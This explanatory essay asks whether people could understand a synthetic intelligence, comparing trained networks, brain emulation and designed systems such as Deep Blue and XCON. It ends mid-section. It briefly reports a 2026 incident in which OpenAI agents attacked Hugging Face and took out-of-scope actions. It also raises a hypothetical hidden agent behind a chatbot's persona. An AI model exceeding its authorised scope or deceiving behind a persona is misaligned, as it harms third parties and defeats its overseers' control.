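# Could people understand a synthetic intelligence, or would it be alien to its builders?

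## What does it mean to understand an intelligence, or to call it alien?

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, his test for machine intelligence, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the person running a calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. His evidence was limited to one simple machine that he had taught a few things by reward and punishment, and he did not consider the experiment a real success.

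The remark fits today's leading AI systems well. Engineers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write the procedure by which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learn. That procedure, rather than an engineer, produces the mechanism that answers questions and writes code.

People disagree about whether anyone could come to understand a synthetic intelligence or it would stay alien to its builders. Some expect an intelligence copied from the human brain to be easier to understand. Others put more trust in systems with non-biological principles, because engineers chose those principles. Both "understand" and "alien" have several meanings, so a claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

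### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a long arithmetic calculation. Its basic part, a unit or "neuron", multiplies each of several input numbers by another number, called a weight, then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4, so the unit passes on 4. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −2, so the unit passes on 0.

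Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer feed the next. Large networks have many billions of weights. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the numbers the units compute, change with every input. Researchers often treat the activations at one stage of the calculation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, which lets them talk about directions and distances inside a network.

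A large language model is a network that processes text. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) describes how developers prepare a model for conversation in two steps. They first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, or train it further, to follow instructions in a dialogue and to take account of human raters' feedback on issues such as toxicity and bias. Developers also train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, using rewards that depend on the outcome of a task.

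In the first of these steps the weights begin as random numbers. The network makes a prediction, and a formula turns the size of its error into a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. The procedure moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

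Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the move. The procedure then repeats with the next batch of text. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as roughly the product of repeating one simple step like this with a vast amount of computing power, and therefore as more grown than designed.

The update formula contains no concept, rule or plan. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, so any concepts or plans the finished network has are there because they helped lower it. Turing saw that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, since a machine's rules should completely describe how it will behave, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning leaves the permanent rules alone and changes only less ambitious ones that hold for a time, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern network, the weights change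 but the formula that updates them is permanent, and its designers understand that formula completely.

Developers can also read every weight and activation exactly, so the difficulty isn't caused by hidden information. Columbia University's *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory for Understanding* argues that nobody can understand a computer by studying only its transistors and their connections, without concepts such as operating system and data structure. Someone with a complete list of weights is in much the same position, and has the added problem that no programmer wrote the equivalent of the operating system.

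### Four kinds of understanding

Someone who can predict what a system will do next understands it in one sense, and Turing accepted that the teacher could have this kind of understanding. A person may also explain behaviour by goals and reasons, as when a chess player says that the program moved its queen because a knight was attacking it. This explanation treats the program as if it were a rational agent, a strategy that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

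The intentional stance takes little effort and often works, but people who adopt it also form expectations about what else the system can do. Shanahan notes that someone who says a thermostat "thinks" it is too cold does not expect to discuss the weather with it, whereas someone who says ChatGPT "thinks" Carlos Alcaraz is the Wimbledon champion does expect to be able to talk to it about tennis. The explanation is good only while those expectations hold, and otherwise misleads people.

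Understanding an intelligence can also mean knowing its mechanism, meaning which internal parts do what and how they interact to produce the behaviour. Or it can mean control, the ability to change the system and foresee the results, including in situations nobody has tried.

A person can have some of these without the others. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. He knew the mechanism exactly, but an observer could watch the program for as long as they liked without learning the mechanism or being able to predict the answers. If that holds for such a small program, observation alone is a poor way to learn the mechanism of a large one. The teacher of a learning machine,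 by contrast, can predict some of its behaviour but knows little about its mechanism.

Control can fail even where training has partly worked. Pachocki's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to one boundary, not trying to manipulate people into giving them access, but they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had been taught elsewhere. Training had changed their behaviour, but it did not carry over to the new situation as far as the trainers wanted. He adds that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

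In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) draw a further distinction within knowledge of the mechanism. Researchers might locate an internal pattern, measure when it is active, and reliably change the output by strengthening or weakening it, without being able to say what the pattern stands for. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what the knowledge is for. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour may not need to know what the pattern means, but an auditor who wants to know whether the system is deceiving its users does.

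### Marr's three levels

In a 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, gave cognitive science its standard way of sorting explanations into three levels. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational level specifies what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level specifies the representations it uses and the procedure it runs on them, and the implementational level specifies the physical hardware.

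The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarizes Marr's example of a cash register, whose task is addition. A few rules define that task, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers makes no difference. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr also wanted to know why a system needs to compute this function at all, which means looking outside the machine. For the cash register, the reason lies in the shop, where a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the goods come out of the basket.

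The procedure might be the one children learn at school: 7 and 8 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 4, 3 and 1 make 8, which gives 85. A calculator that works in binary reaches the same answer by different steps. Its physical implementation is wires and transistors, while an abacus uses beads. Different procedures can do the same task, and each can run on different hardware, so we can't tell from the 85 on the display how the machine carries.

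The developers of a trained network know the bottom level, because they chose the chips and the arithmetic. They know the top level only partly. They know what they trained the network to do, but a goal such as "predict the next token" doesn't specify which smaller tasks the parts of the finished network carry out in order to predict well. The middle level is the procedure that training found, and researchers mostly mean this level when they complain that nobody knows how these systems work. A developer who claims to know how a model works and a critic who denies it can therefore both be right, if the developer means the hardware and the training and the critic means the learned procedure.

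### Five senses of "alien"

Pierucci and colleagues point out that writers on AI use "alien" for quite different properties. They group an unusual origin with an unusual profile of abilities, but the two are better kept apart. An exact computer copy of a human brain that ran a thousand times faster would have a human origin but abilities very unlike a human's.

Pachocki uses the word in both senses. On origin, he argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than the one that produced human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalizes from them as a person would. This argument undermines the assumption of similarity but doesn't show that the results must differ. On abilities, he writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence, and that a system can become very useful or very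 dangerous by surpassing people in enough respects, even if it doesn't match them in all.

Being alien in either sense gives little reason to expect that people cannot understand the system. A pocket calculator has a non-biological origin and extremely uneven abilities, being superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, but its makers understand it completely.

A system may also have alien goals. If it cared only about raising its score on a test, few people would share its goal, but anyone could state it. Pierucci and colleagues treat goals that diverge from human intentions as still describable in human terms. They also mention the hypothesis that behind a chatbot's friendly character is an underlying agent with its own, possibly inscrutable, psychology. The goals of such an agent might not be describable in human terms.

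People can follow some ideas that they would have been unlikely to think of. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find such ideas. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring "idea atoms", then trained one model to score how coherent a combination of atoms would be as a piece of research. They trained another to score its availability, meaning how well placed any existing community of authors was to propose it. Finally, they searched for combinations that scored high on coherence and low on availability.

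A test of the method used only data from before 2025 and checked the results against papers from 2025. A selection of less than 1% of the candidates recovered combinations from those papers at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, with extra weight on unavailability, the rate was 3.24 times chance. The recovered combinations had appeared in ordinary conference papers, so researchers could clearly understand them. This sort of alienness depends on what a research community happens to know and like, and it fades as the ideas are explained.

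In the last and strongest sense, a system might use concepts that people cannot form. Pierucci and colleagues call such an internal distinction a xeno-representation. They argue that trained models could contain some, but leave it to experiments to show whether any do. A distinction does not qualify merely because a language lacks a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can still see the difference. No explanation would help people grasp a xeno-representation, because no adequate human concept exists to explain it with. This is the only one of the five senses that puts some understanding out of reach in principle. Even then, although people could not translate the distinction, they might still locate it, predict its effects and control it.

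One system can be alien in some of these senses and familiar in others. Shanahan calls the behaviour of language models very human-like on the surface and what goes on underneath "radically exotic". A person learns language with a body, among other speakers in a shared world, while a language model learns from a large collection of text. A chat system also picks each token partly by chance, so every conversation is one branch of a huge tree of possible conversations. A user can return to an earlier point and follow another branch, which is impossible in a human conversation. These differences in how the model originated and works leave open whether its concepts are strange, since it learned them from what people wrote.

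### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a way to think about such mixtures in his 1984 paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to the science writer Philip Ball (2022), Sloman started from the view that minds plainly come in more than one kind. He wanted researchers to describe each kind by what it can and cannot do, using what they had learned about animals and computers as well as people, instead of looking for a single line between things with and without minds or arranging minds along a single scale. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) later took up the task by equating all minds with software. Many philosophers reject that assumption, but it makes it possible to prove things about the space of possible minds, such as that it contains infinitely many.

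The idea also casts doubt on the assumption that the human mind is the easier kind to understand. Sloman (2002), in *Can we design a mind*, reports that some people regard the minds that evolution produced as inherently unintelligible, a tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. He defends the opposite view, that possible designs for minds form a space with an intelligible structure. People now make a similar complaint about training, which, like evolution, keeps what works whether or not anyone could understand it. Turing had compared teaching machines to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

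Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, has done much to keep Sloman's phrase in use. His *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) includes minds that arose on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every form of artificial intelligence that people might build. He also gives a good example of how unfamiliar the process behind a familiar performance can be. He ran DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from scratch and reached human level or better in many of them. As it learned Space Invaders, he watched the gunship do nothing useful for hours before it became very good. He concluded that the program had no grasp of the objects and simple rules through which a person understands the game. He based this conclusion on watching it play, and did not report looking inside the network.

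Builders could enter this space by three routes. A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces one particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. A brain-inspired system borrows some principles of the brain without copying any one brain. Examples are the network models that Shanahan once built from spiking neurons, units that signal in brief pulses as nerve cells do. A synthetic system uses principles that its builders did not copy from the brain. Today's language models are mainly synthetic, despite the name "neural network". The loose idea of many simple connected units comes from the brain, but the models' builders did not take the training procedure or the arrangement of the layers from measurements of any brain.

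Synthetic systems can be written by hand or learned. In the symbolic AI of Shanahan's early career, engineers wrote statements about the world in a logical language, along with rules for reasoning from them, so they could say what each part was for. In a learned system, engineers design only the architecture and the training procedure. In a brain emulation, they would copy a mechanism produced by evolution and one person's life.

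## Would an intelligence modelled on the human brain be easier to understand?

The main reason to expect a copied mind to be easier to understand is that people could already know the person it was copied from. Someone talking to an accurate emulation of an old friend would know what made the friend laugh, which subjects to avoid, and roughly how the friend would take bad news, even if nobody could explain how the friend's brain worked. With a new synthetic system, they would have to find all of this out.

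### Human motives

People predict one another partly by using their own minds as a model. To guess how a colleague will react to missing a promotion, a person imagines missing it, notices some anger or relief, and expects something similar in the colleague. Philosophers call this account the simulation theory of mind-reading. The method requires no knowledge of the brain, but the two minds must work in much the same way.

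Human beings meet this condition fairly well. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, and he draws all of them as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities may seem about as different as two people's can be, but someone examining both brains might be unable to tell which was whose.

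An emulation would start with a human-like mind, while a synthetic system could have almost any kind of mind. In *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*, the blogger Milan quotes Bostrom's prediction that most AIs will probably be "extremely alien", with different cognitive architectures from biological minds and possibly very different goals. Bostrom sees no reason to expect a generic AI to feel love, hate or pride, because these are complex adaptations that would take deliberate and expensive effort to recreate. In a version of the argument for Slate, excerpted on the site Afflictor, he argues that an AI's motives could be less human than those of a green, scaly space alien, which would at least have evolved and so would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring.

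Bostrom wrote this before today's large language models and assumed that builders would have to put human sentiments into an AI on purpose. Language models learn from human writing, so they pick up human ways of talking about love and pride without anyone building them in. They may or may not also pick up anything like the sentiments themselves. But the claim that human-like behaviour would take a lot of effort to produce looks weaker than it did in 2014, at least for conversation.

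People don't understand one another especially well. They misjudge strangers and sometimes their own families, and they often give wrong accounts of their own reasons. An emulation of a gifted liar would lie just as skilfully, and its acquaintances could predict its behaviour and explain it by its motives about as well as they could the original person's. They would know no more about its mechanism than about how their own brains work.

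### Why borrowing from the brain could be worse than copying it

An intelligence that borrows only some principles of the brain may not be familiar enough to its builders to be easier to understand. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares brain emulations with synthetic ("de novo") AI and brain-inspired ("neuromorphic") AI.

Eth reports that Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the most dangerous kind. Bostrom expects it to be messier than an AI designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align, meaning to give the values its builders want. An emulation might be messier still, but it would have compassion and other human values to the extent that the person it copied did. A brain-inspired AI would be messy and lack that compassion. Eth draws the result as a J-shaped curve in which expected safety first falls as an AI becomes more like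 a brain, then climbs steeply as the AI approaches a full copy, and ends higher than it began.

The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. It also ranks the routes by safety, although Eth's reasons are partly about understanding. He expects that people could use psychology and psychiatry to help screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and these fields have no equivalent for a synthetic mind. He also points out that brains tolerate small disturbances, so a minor copying error might do little harm.

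Bostrom is less sure about emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, he considers the claim that people understand the performance of brain emulations better than that of other AI. He replies that people would have less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and that designers could carefully build a synthetic AI that people can understand. He also worries that attempting emulation would produce brain-inspired AI along the way.

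According to Eth, emulation requires detailed knowledge of the brain, whereas a brain-inspired system requires some general principles, and its builders can fill the gaps in their knowledge with algorithms of their own. Because the result would mix features of the brain with invented algorithms, neither human intuition nor an engineer's design documents would be a reliable guide to its behaviour.

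Bostrom's hope that a synthetic AI would be clear depends on people designing it. But today's leading systems learned their procedures through training. If those procedures are as tangled as a brain, these systems are already as messy as he feared brain-inspired AI would be, and Eth's curve starts too high.

### Copying a mind without a theory of it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the best-known plan for emulation, which is to copy a brain from a detailed scan of its structure. This plan requires surprisingly little understanding of how the brain works.

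They distinguish emulation from simulation with a short definition. Suppose that a system has a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, receives an input $I$ and gives an output $O(t)$, so that

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

The function $f$ takes the system from one state to the next, and $g$ turns its state into behaviour. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if we can also pair each of its states with one of the original's so that both systems move between states in the same way. A chatbot that imitated someone's emails perfectly, but through different internal steps, would be a simulation. A system can meet the definition of an emulation without anyone knowing why $f$ produces intelligence.

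A copy of a brain probably cannot keep matching the original exactly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, and even three neurons can form such a system. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Technicians would first preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford broadly agreed that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Software would then use the images to build a model of the brain. It would trace each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other), identify the types of cell, and estimate properties such as the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer would run the model,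 along with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

During the run, each simulated part changes only in response to its own state and the signals that reach it. One simple rule of this kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaking bucket of electrical charge:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,(V_{\text{rest}} - V) + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $V$ is the neuron's voltage and $\Delta t$ is a short time step. The middle term lets the voltage leak back towards its resting value, $V_{\text{rest}}$, and a larger $\tau$ makes the leak slower. The sum adds the strength $w_i$ of every connection whose sending neuron has just fired ($s_i$ is 1 if it fired and 0 otherwise). When $V$ passes a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A programmer can apply this rule to billions of neurons without knowing what any of them is for.

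Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that to emulate a brain, people need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but don't need to understand the whole. They give the example of synchronized oscillations, which may be how the brain ties concepts together. If these arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model will produce them even if the modellers don't know that they matter.

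The plan still requires some understanding of the brain. Before they scan, researchers have to know which details are relevant. To reconstruct the brain, they have to know how a synapse's appearance under a microscope relates to its function, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among their main uncertainties. To test the result, they have to know enough to recognize normal brain activity and behaviour.

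How much theory the builders need depends partly on how finely they copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. A coarse model needs little computing power but a lot of theory, because its builders have to know what each brain region computes. A finer model needs less theory but far more computing power. Most participants at their workshop favoured levels from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

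Emulating a brain assumes that at some level well above single atoms, the finer details stop mattering. Computers have such a level, so a program that emulates an old games console can copy its logic operations and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and it is not yet known whether brains have one or where it would be.

Someone could therefore emulate a human brain on a computer without anyone being able to explain its intelligence. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined that neuroscience might remain very poor while scanning and computing became good enough to run an emulation. He added that even people who built a near-human intelligence, or who could watch it think, might find it very hard to understand what it is doing. Sandberg and Bostrom are more hopeful about what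 would follow, because they expect a working emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Many hopes for emulation rest on the connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Everything and More* (2022) that this map omits too much. Serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals change how neurons respond without changing how they connect. These neuromodulators can activate or silence an entire circuit. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. Eth adds that neurons also influence one another through local electric fields and through chemicals that diffuse in the fluid between cells.

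This is a strong objection to copying the wiring alone. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose preferred levels of detail already include ion channels and chemical concentrations. But emulation attracts people because they hope to do it without understanding the whole brain, and each further layer of chemistry that turns out to matter adds to what they must measure and know.

Mandelbaum also describes how a copy of the brain could be unfamiliar. Some theories hold that conscious feeling depends on the brain's biology, and if they are right, an emulation might feel nothing. He suspects that desire and motivation involve feeling, so the emulation might lack those too. Without desires, it might have no beliefs either, since part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause action. The emulation would then be a giant calculator that people could neither control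 nor understand, because they couldn't reason with it as they would with a person and would have built it without learning how it works.

Much of this is open to doubt. Many philosophers think a state counts as a desire because of what it leads someone to do, whether or not it comes with a feeling. And if the emulation behaved like the original, it would still ask for coffee, and its friends could predict it as before. The argument is stronger when the copy is flawed, because builders who had relied on knowing the person would have few other ways to understand it.

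### Worms, flies and mice

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student trying to build digital brains of small animals, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have still not emulated the worm's brain activity in a computer. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves.

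Biologists understand a number of the worm's circuits, but can't yet combine them into an account of the whole worm. In the 1980s, for instance, they worked out which neurons make it back away from a touch. Mandelbaum therefore goes too far in writing that researchers have little idea what function any of the worm's connections serve.

Flies have given more encouraging results. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. According to the McGovern Institute, hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders spent six years mapping the brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, with the help of several AI tools. At about the same time, two groups published models based on fly wiring.

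Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled part of the fly's visual system. They took the connections among 64 types of cell from existing maps, but the maps did not show exactly how strong the connections were or how quickly each cell responded. They found these values by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. The simulated cells still behaved in ways that agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, and the cell types known to detect motion in flies also did so in the model.

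Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled most of the fly's brain, more than 125,000 neurons, without any training. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule, and used the map of the brain's connections and each neuron's likely chemical signal to set how strongly it would excite or inhibit the others. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. They tested the model's predictions about the neurons in between on living flies, with considerable success. The model ignored neuromodulators and the background activity of resting neurons, so it was a long way from an emulation.

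Both results support the idea of copying, since the models produced realistic activity that the modellers had not put in by hand. However, Lappalainen's group could choose a training task only because they already knew that this part of the brain detects motion. Copying is meant to avoid the need for a theory of the brain, but it has worked best where researchers already had one. In the McGovern Institute's article, the MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete says that such work shows promise, and that the challenge is to do it for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do.

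Maps of whole mammal brains are further off. In 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons as the mouse watched videos. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a map of the whole mouse brain.

### What researchers can record, repeat and change

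A human emulation would be far easier to study than a person. Eth describes the limits of the tools for studying biological brains. Scanners such as MRI cover the whole brain but blur together huge numbers of cells. Electrodes can follow single neurons or small groups, but only a few signals at a time. Electron microscopes show the finest structure, but only in slices of dead brain, which have no activity to record. An emulation, like a trained network, is a computation, so it has none of these problems.

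| | Living brain | Brain emulation | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A sample of cells, or averages over many | Every variable in the model | Every weight and activation |
| Repeat exactly | Impossible, because the brain has changed since | Possible from a saved state | Possible from a saved state |
| Alter | Drugs, electrodes and surgery, often with lasting damage | Any variable, with a backup | Any weight or activation, with a backup |

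Exact repetition makes it easier to tell what caused a change in behaviour. A neuroscientist who stimulates a cell and sees behaviour change has to average over many trials to find out whether it would have changed anyway. Someone with a trained network can run the same input twice, change one activation in the second run, and attribute every difference in the output to that change. This requires keeping the random choices the same in both runs, and sometimes even the order in which the chips round off numbers. An emulation would allow the same comparison.

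The trained network still has some advantages over an emulation. It already exists, and it can be recorded completely because it consists only of its weights, its activations and the code that runs them. Even a complete record of an emulation would contain only what the builders had chosen to model. If they had left out a chemical that mattered in the original brain, the record would not reveal it. Experiments on an emulated person would also raise moral objections, since the emulation might be able to suffer.

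### A chip that neuroscientists could not explain

People can have a complete record of a system and still not understand how it works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare the methods' findings with how the chip actually works.

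Jonas and Kording worked with a miniature version of the emulation plan. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, reconstructed its wiring from the images, and written a program that simulated it transistor by transistor. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, treated each game as a behaviour, and recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors.

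They began by disabling the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to small areas of a brain. Disabling any one of about 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of roughly as many others stopped none. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and one game happened to depend on it when the others did not. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong has a function specific to that game.

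Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, but they played no direct part in producing that brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip revealed rhythms like those in recordings from brains. Reducing the recordings to a few main patterns revealed the clock signal and the signals for reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

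The comparison with brains is imperfect. A neuron is not a transistor, three games are a narrow range of behaviour, and a neuroscientist would normally design experiments around a hypothesis instead of applying every method to a mass of recordings. But the researchers had better data on the chip than anyone has ever had on a brain, and the chip is far simpler. They lacked concepts like "register" and "adder", which engineers use to divide up the chip. Someone with an emulated brain would have the same access and would still need to find the brain's equivalents of the adder. Researchers who study trained networks face the same task.

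### Faster and edited minds

An emulation would be most familiar on its first day. The economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates Eth reports, thinks emulations might generally run about 1,000 times faster than biological people, and perhaps sometimes a million times faster. At 1,000 times, a minute's pause in a conversation would last the emulation almost 17 hours, and if its friends went away for a week, it would live another 19 years before they returned. What they knew about it would quickly go out of date, even if each of its thoughts were still a human thought and a slow replay of any few minutes were easy to follow. The builders could avoid this by restarting it from the original scan every morning, but it would then lose everything it had learned.

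Editing an emulation raises a different problem. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces an argument that software is much easier to experiment with than living tissue. For example, someone could add neurons to one area of an emulation's cortex, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happens. Eth notes that every modification would carry some risk of changing an emulation's values, although he expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into something they didn't want to be. Drawing on Hanson, he also raises the prospect that market forces would select emulations, and the adjustments to their minds, for profit.

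The builders could copy the brain without knowing what its parts were for, but they would need some of that knowledge to predict the effect of an edit. Their intuitions about people would also become less reliable with each change. Doctors have seen what drugs and strokes do to people, which would give the builders some idea of what to expect from small changes, but would help much less with an emulation that had an extra billion neurons and several centuries of experience. The builders might not have long to catch up, either. Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015), which covers both biologically inspired AI and AI engineered from scratch, explains that the step from human-level to superintelligent AI could be very rapid, according to Penguin Random House's catalogue.

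## Do builders understand a synthetic system because they built it?

A team that copied a brain could end up with a working mind and no theory of how it works. A team that designs a system from its own principles seems more likely to understand it, to the extent that the team decided what each part was for. Builders make far fewer of those decisions in a modern AI system than they did thirty years ago.

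### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a well-known version of this intuition in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. He imagined small carts with a few sensors wired to their motors. Suppose a cart has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side. A lamp on the left then makes the right wheel turn faster, so the cart swings towards the lamp and speeds up. An onlooker would probably call it aggressive. With the wires uncrossed, the cart turns away, and the onlooker would call it timid.

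According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, the introduction to a computer simulation of the carts, other simple designs behave in ways that people might describe as love, foresight or even optimism. Braitenberg drew from these designs a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", which holds that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. The aggressive cart has only two wires, but someone who watched it for an hour might propose that it has a target detector, a memory and a mood.

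The law compares inventors with outside observers, so it gives inventors an advantage only in understanding mechanisms they invented. If a search procedure found the mechanism, the builders have to analyse it like everyone else, although they can at least look inside the system.

### Deep Blue and XCON

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, is one of the clearest examples of a designed system. Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it with Murray Campbell, credit its success to a chip that searched through chess moves, heavy parallel processing, search extensions (following some lines of play further than others), a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the machine used 480 of these custom chips, which together examined about 200 million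 positions a second.

The machine tried its possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and so on. At the end of each line of play, the evaluation function scored the position $p$. In simplified form, it added up features $f_i$, such as the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

$$E(p) = \sum_i w_i f_i(p)$$

The machine then worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best move available. If one move let the opponent choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to the machine, that move was worth −1. If another left only positions worth +1 and +2, it was worth +1, and the machine played it.

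The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added more for the known weaknesses of computer players. They could therefore explain any move by pointing to the line of play and the scores that led the machine to choose it. But they could not predict its moves, because three minutes of search covered about 36 billion positions, which nobody could work through in their head.

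XCON, a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computer systems, had a different problem. It was an expert system, which applied rules its builders had collected from specialists. One rule might be to add a controller if a customer's order includes a disk drive and no controller has a free port. The program repeatedly looked for rules whose conditions the order met and applied one. This changed the order and therefore which rules applied next.

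An engineer could read any one of these rules. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 of them, and that about half changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. Since one rule could affect another by altering the order, an engineer who edited a rule might have to think about any of the others, and 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs.

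Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, write that large rule-based systems are difficult to maintain because people usually don't specify clearly what function each rule performs. A rule records what to do, but a later reader may not be able to tell whether it reflects an electrical limit or only stops another rule from applying too early. DEC's products were also too complicated for one person to know them all, so the maintainers of XCON divided its rules into modules and specialized. People had written every line of XCON, but no one person had written all of it, and nobody had documented how the rules would interact. DEC eventually developed a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

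### A circuit that nobody designed

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, went further and left the design to a search procedure. He used a chip with a grid of 64 by 64 logic cells that software could rewire, and confined the circuit to a 10 by 10 corner. The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't supply one. Each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the waves' periods were about 100,000 times longer.

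A string of 1,800 bits specified the wiring and function of all 100 cells. Thompson started with 50 random strings. His program loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and calculated a score:

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

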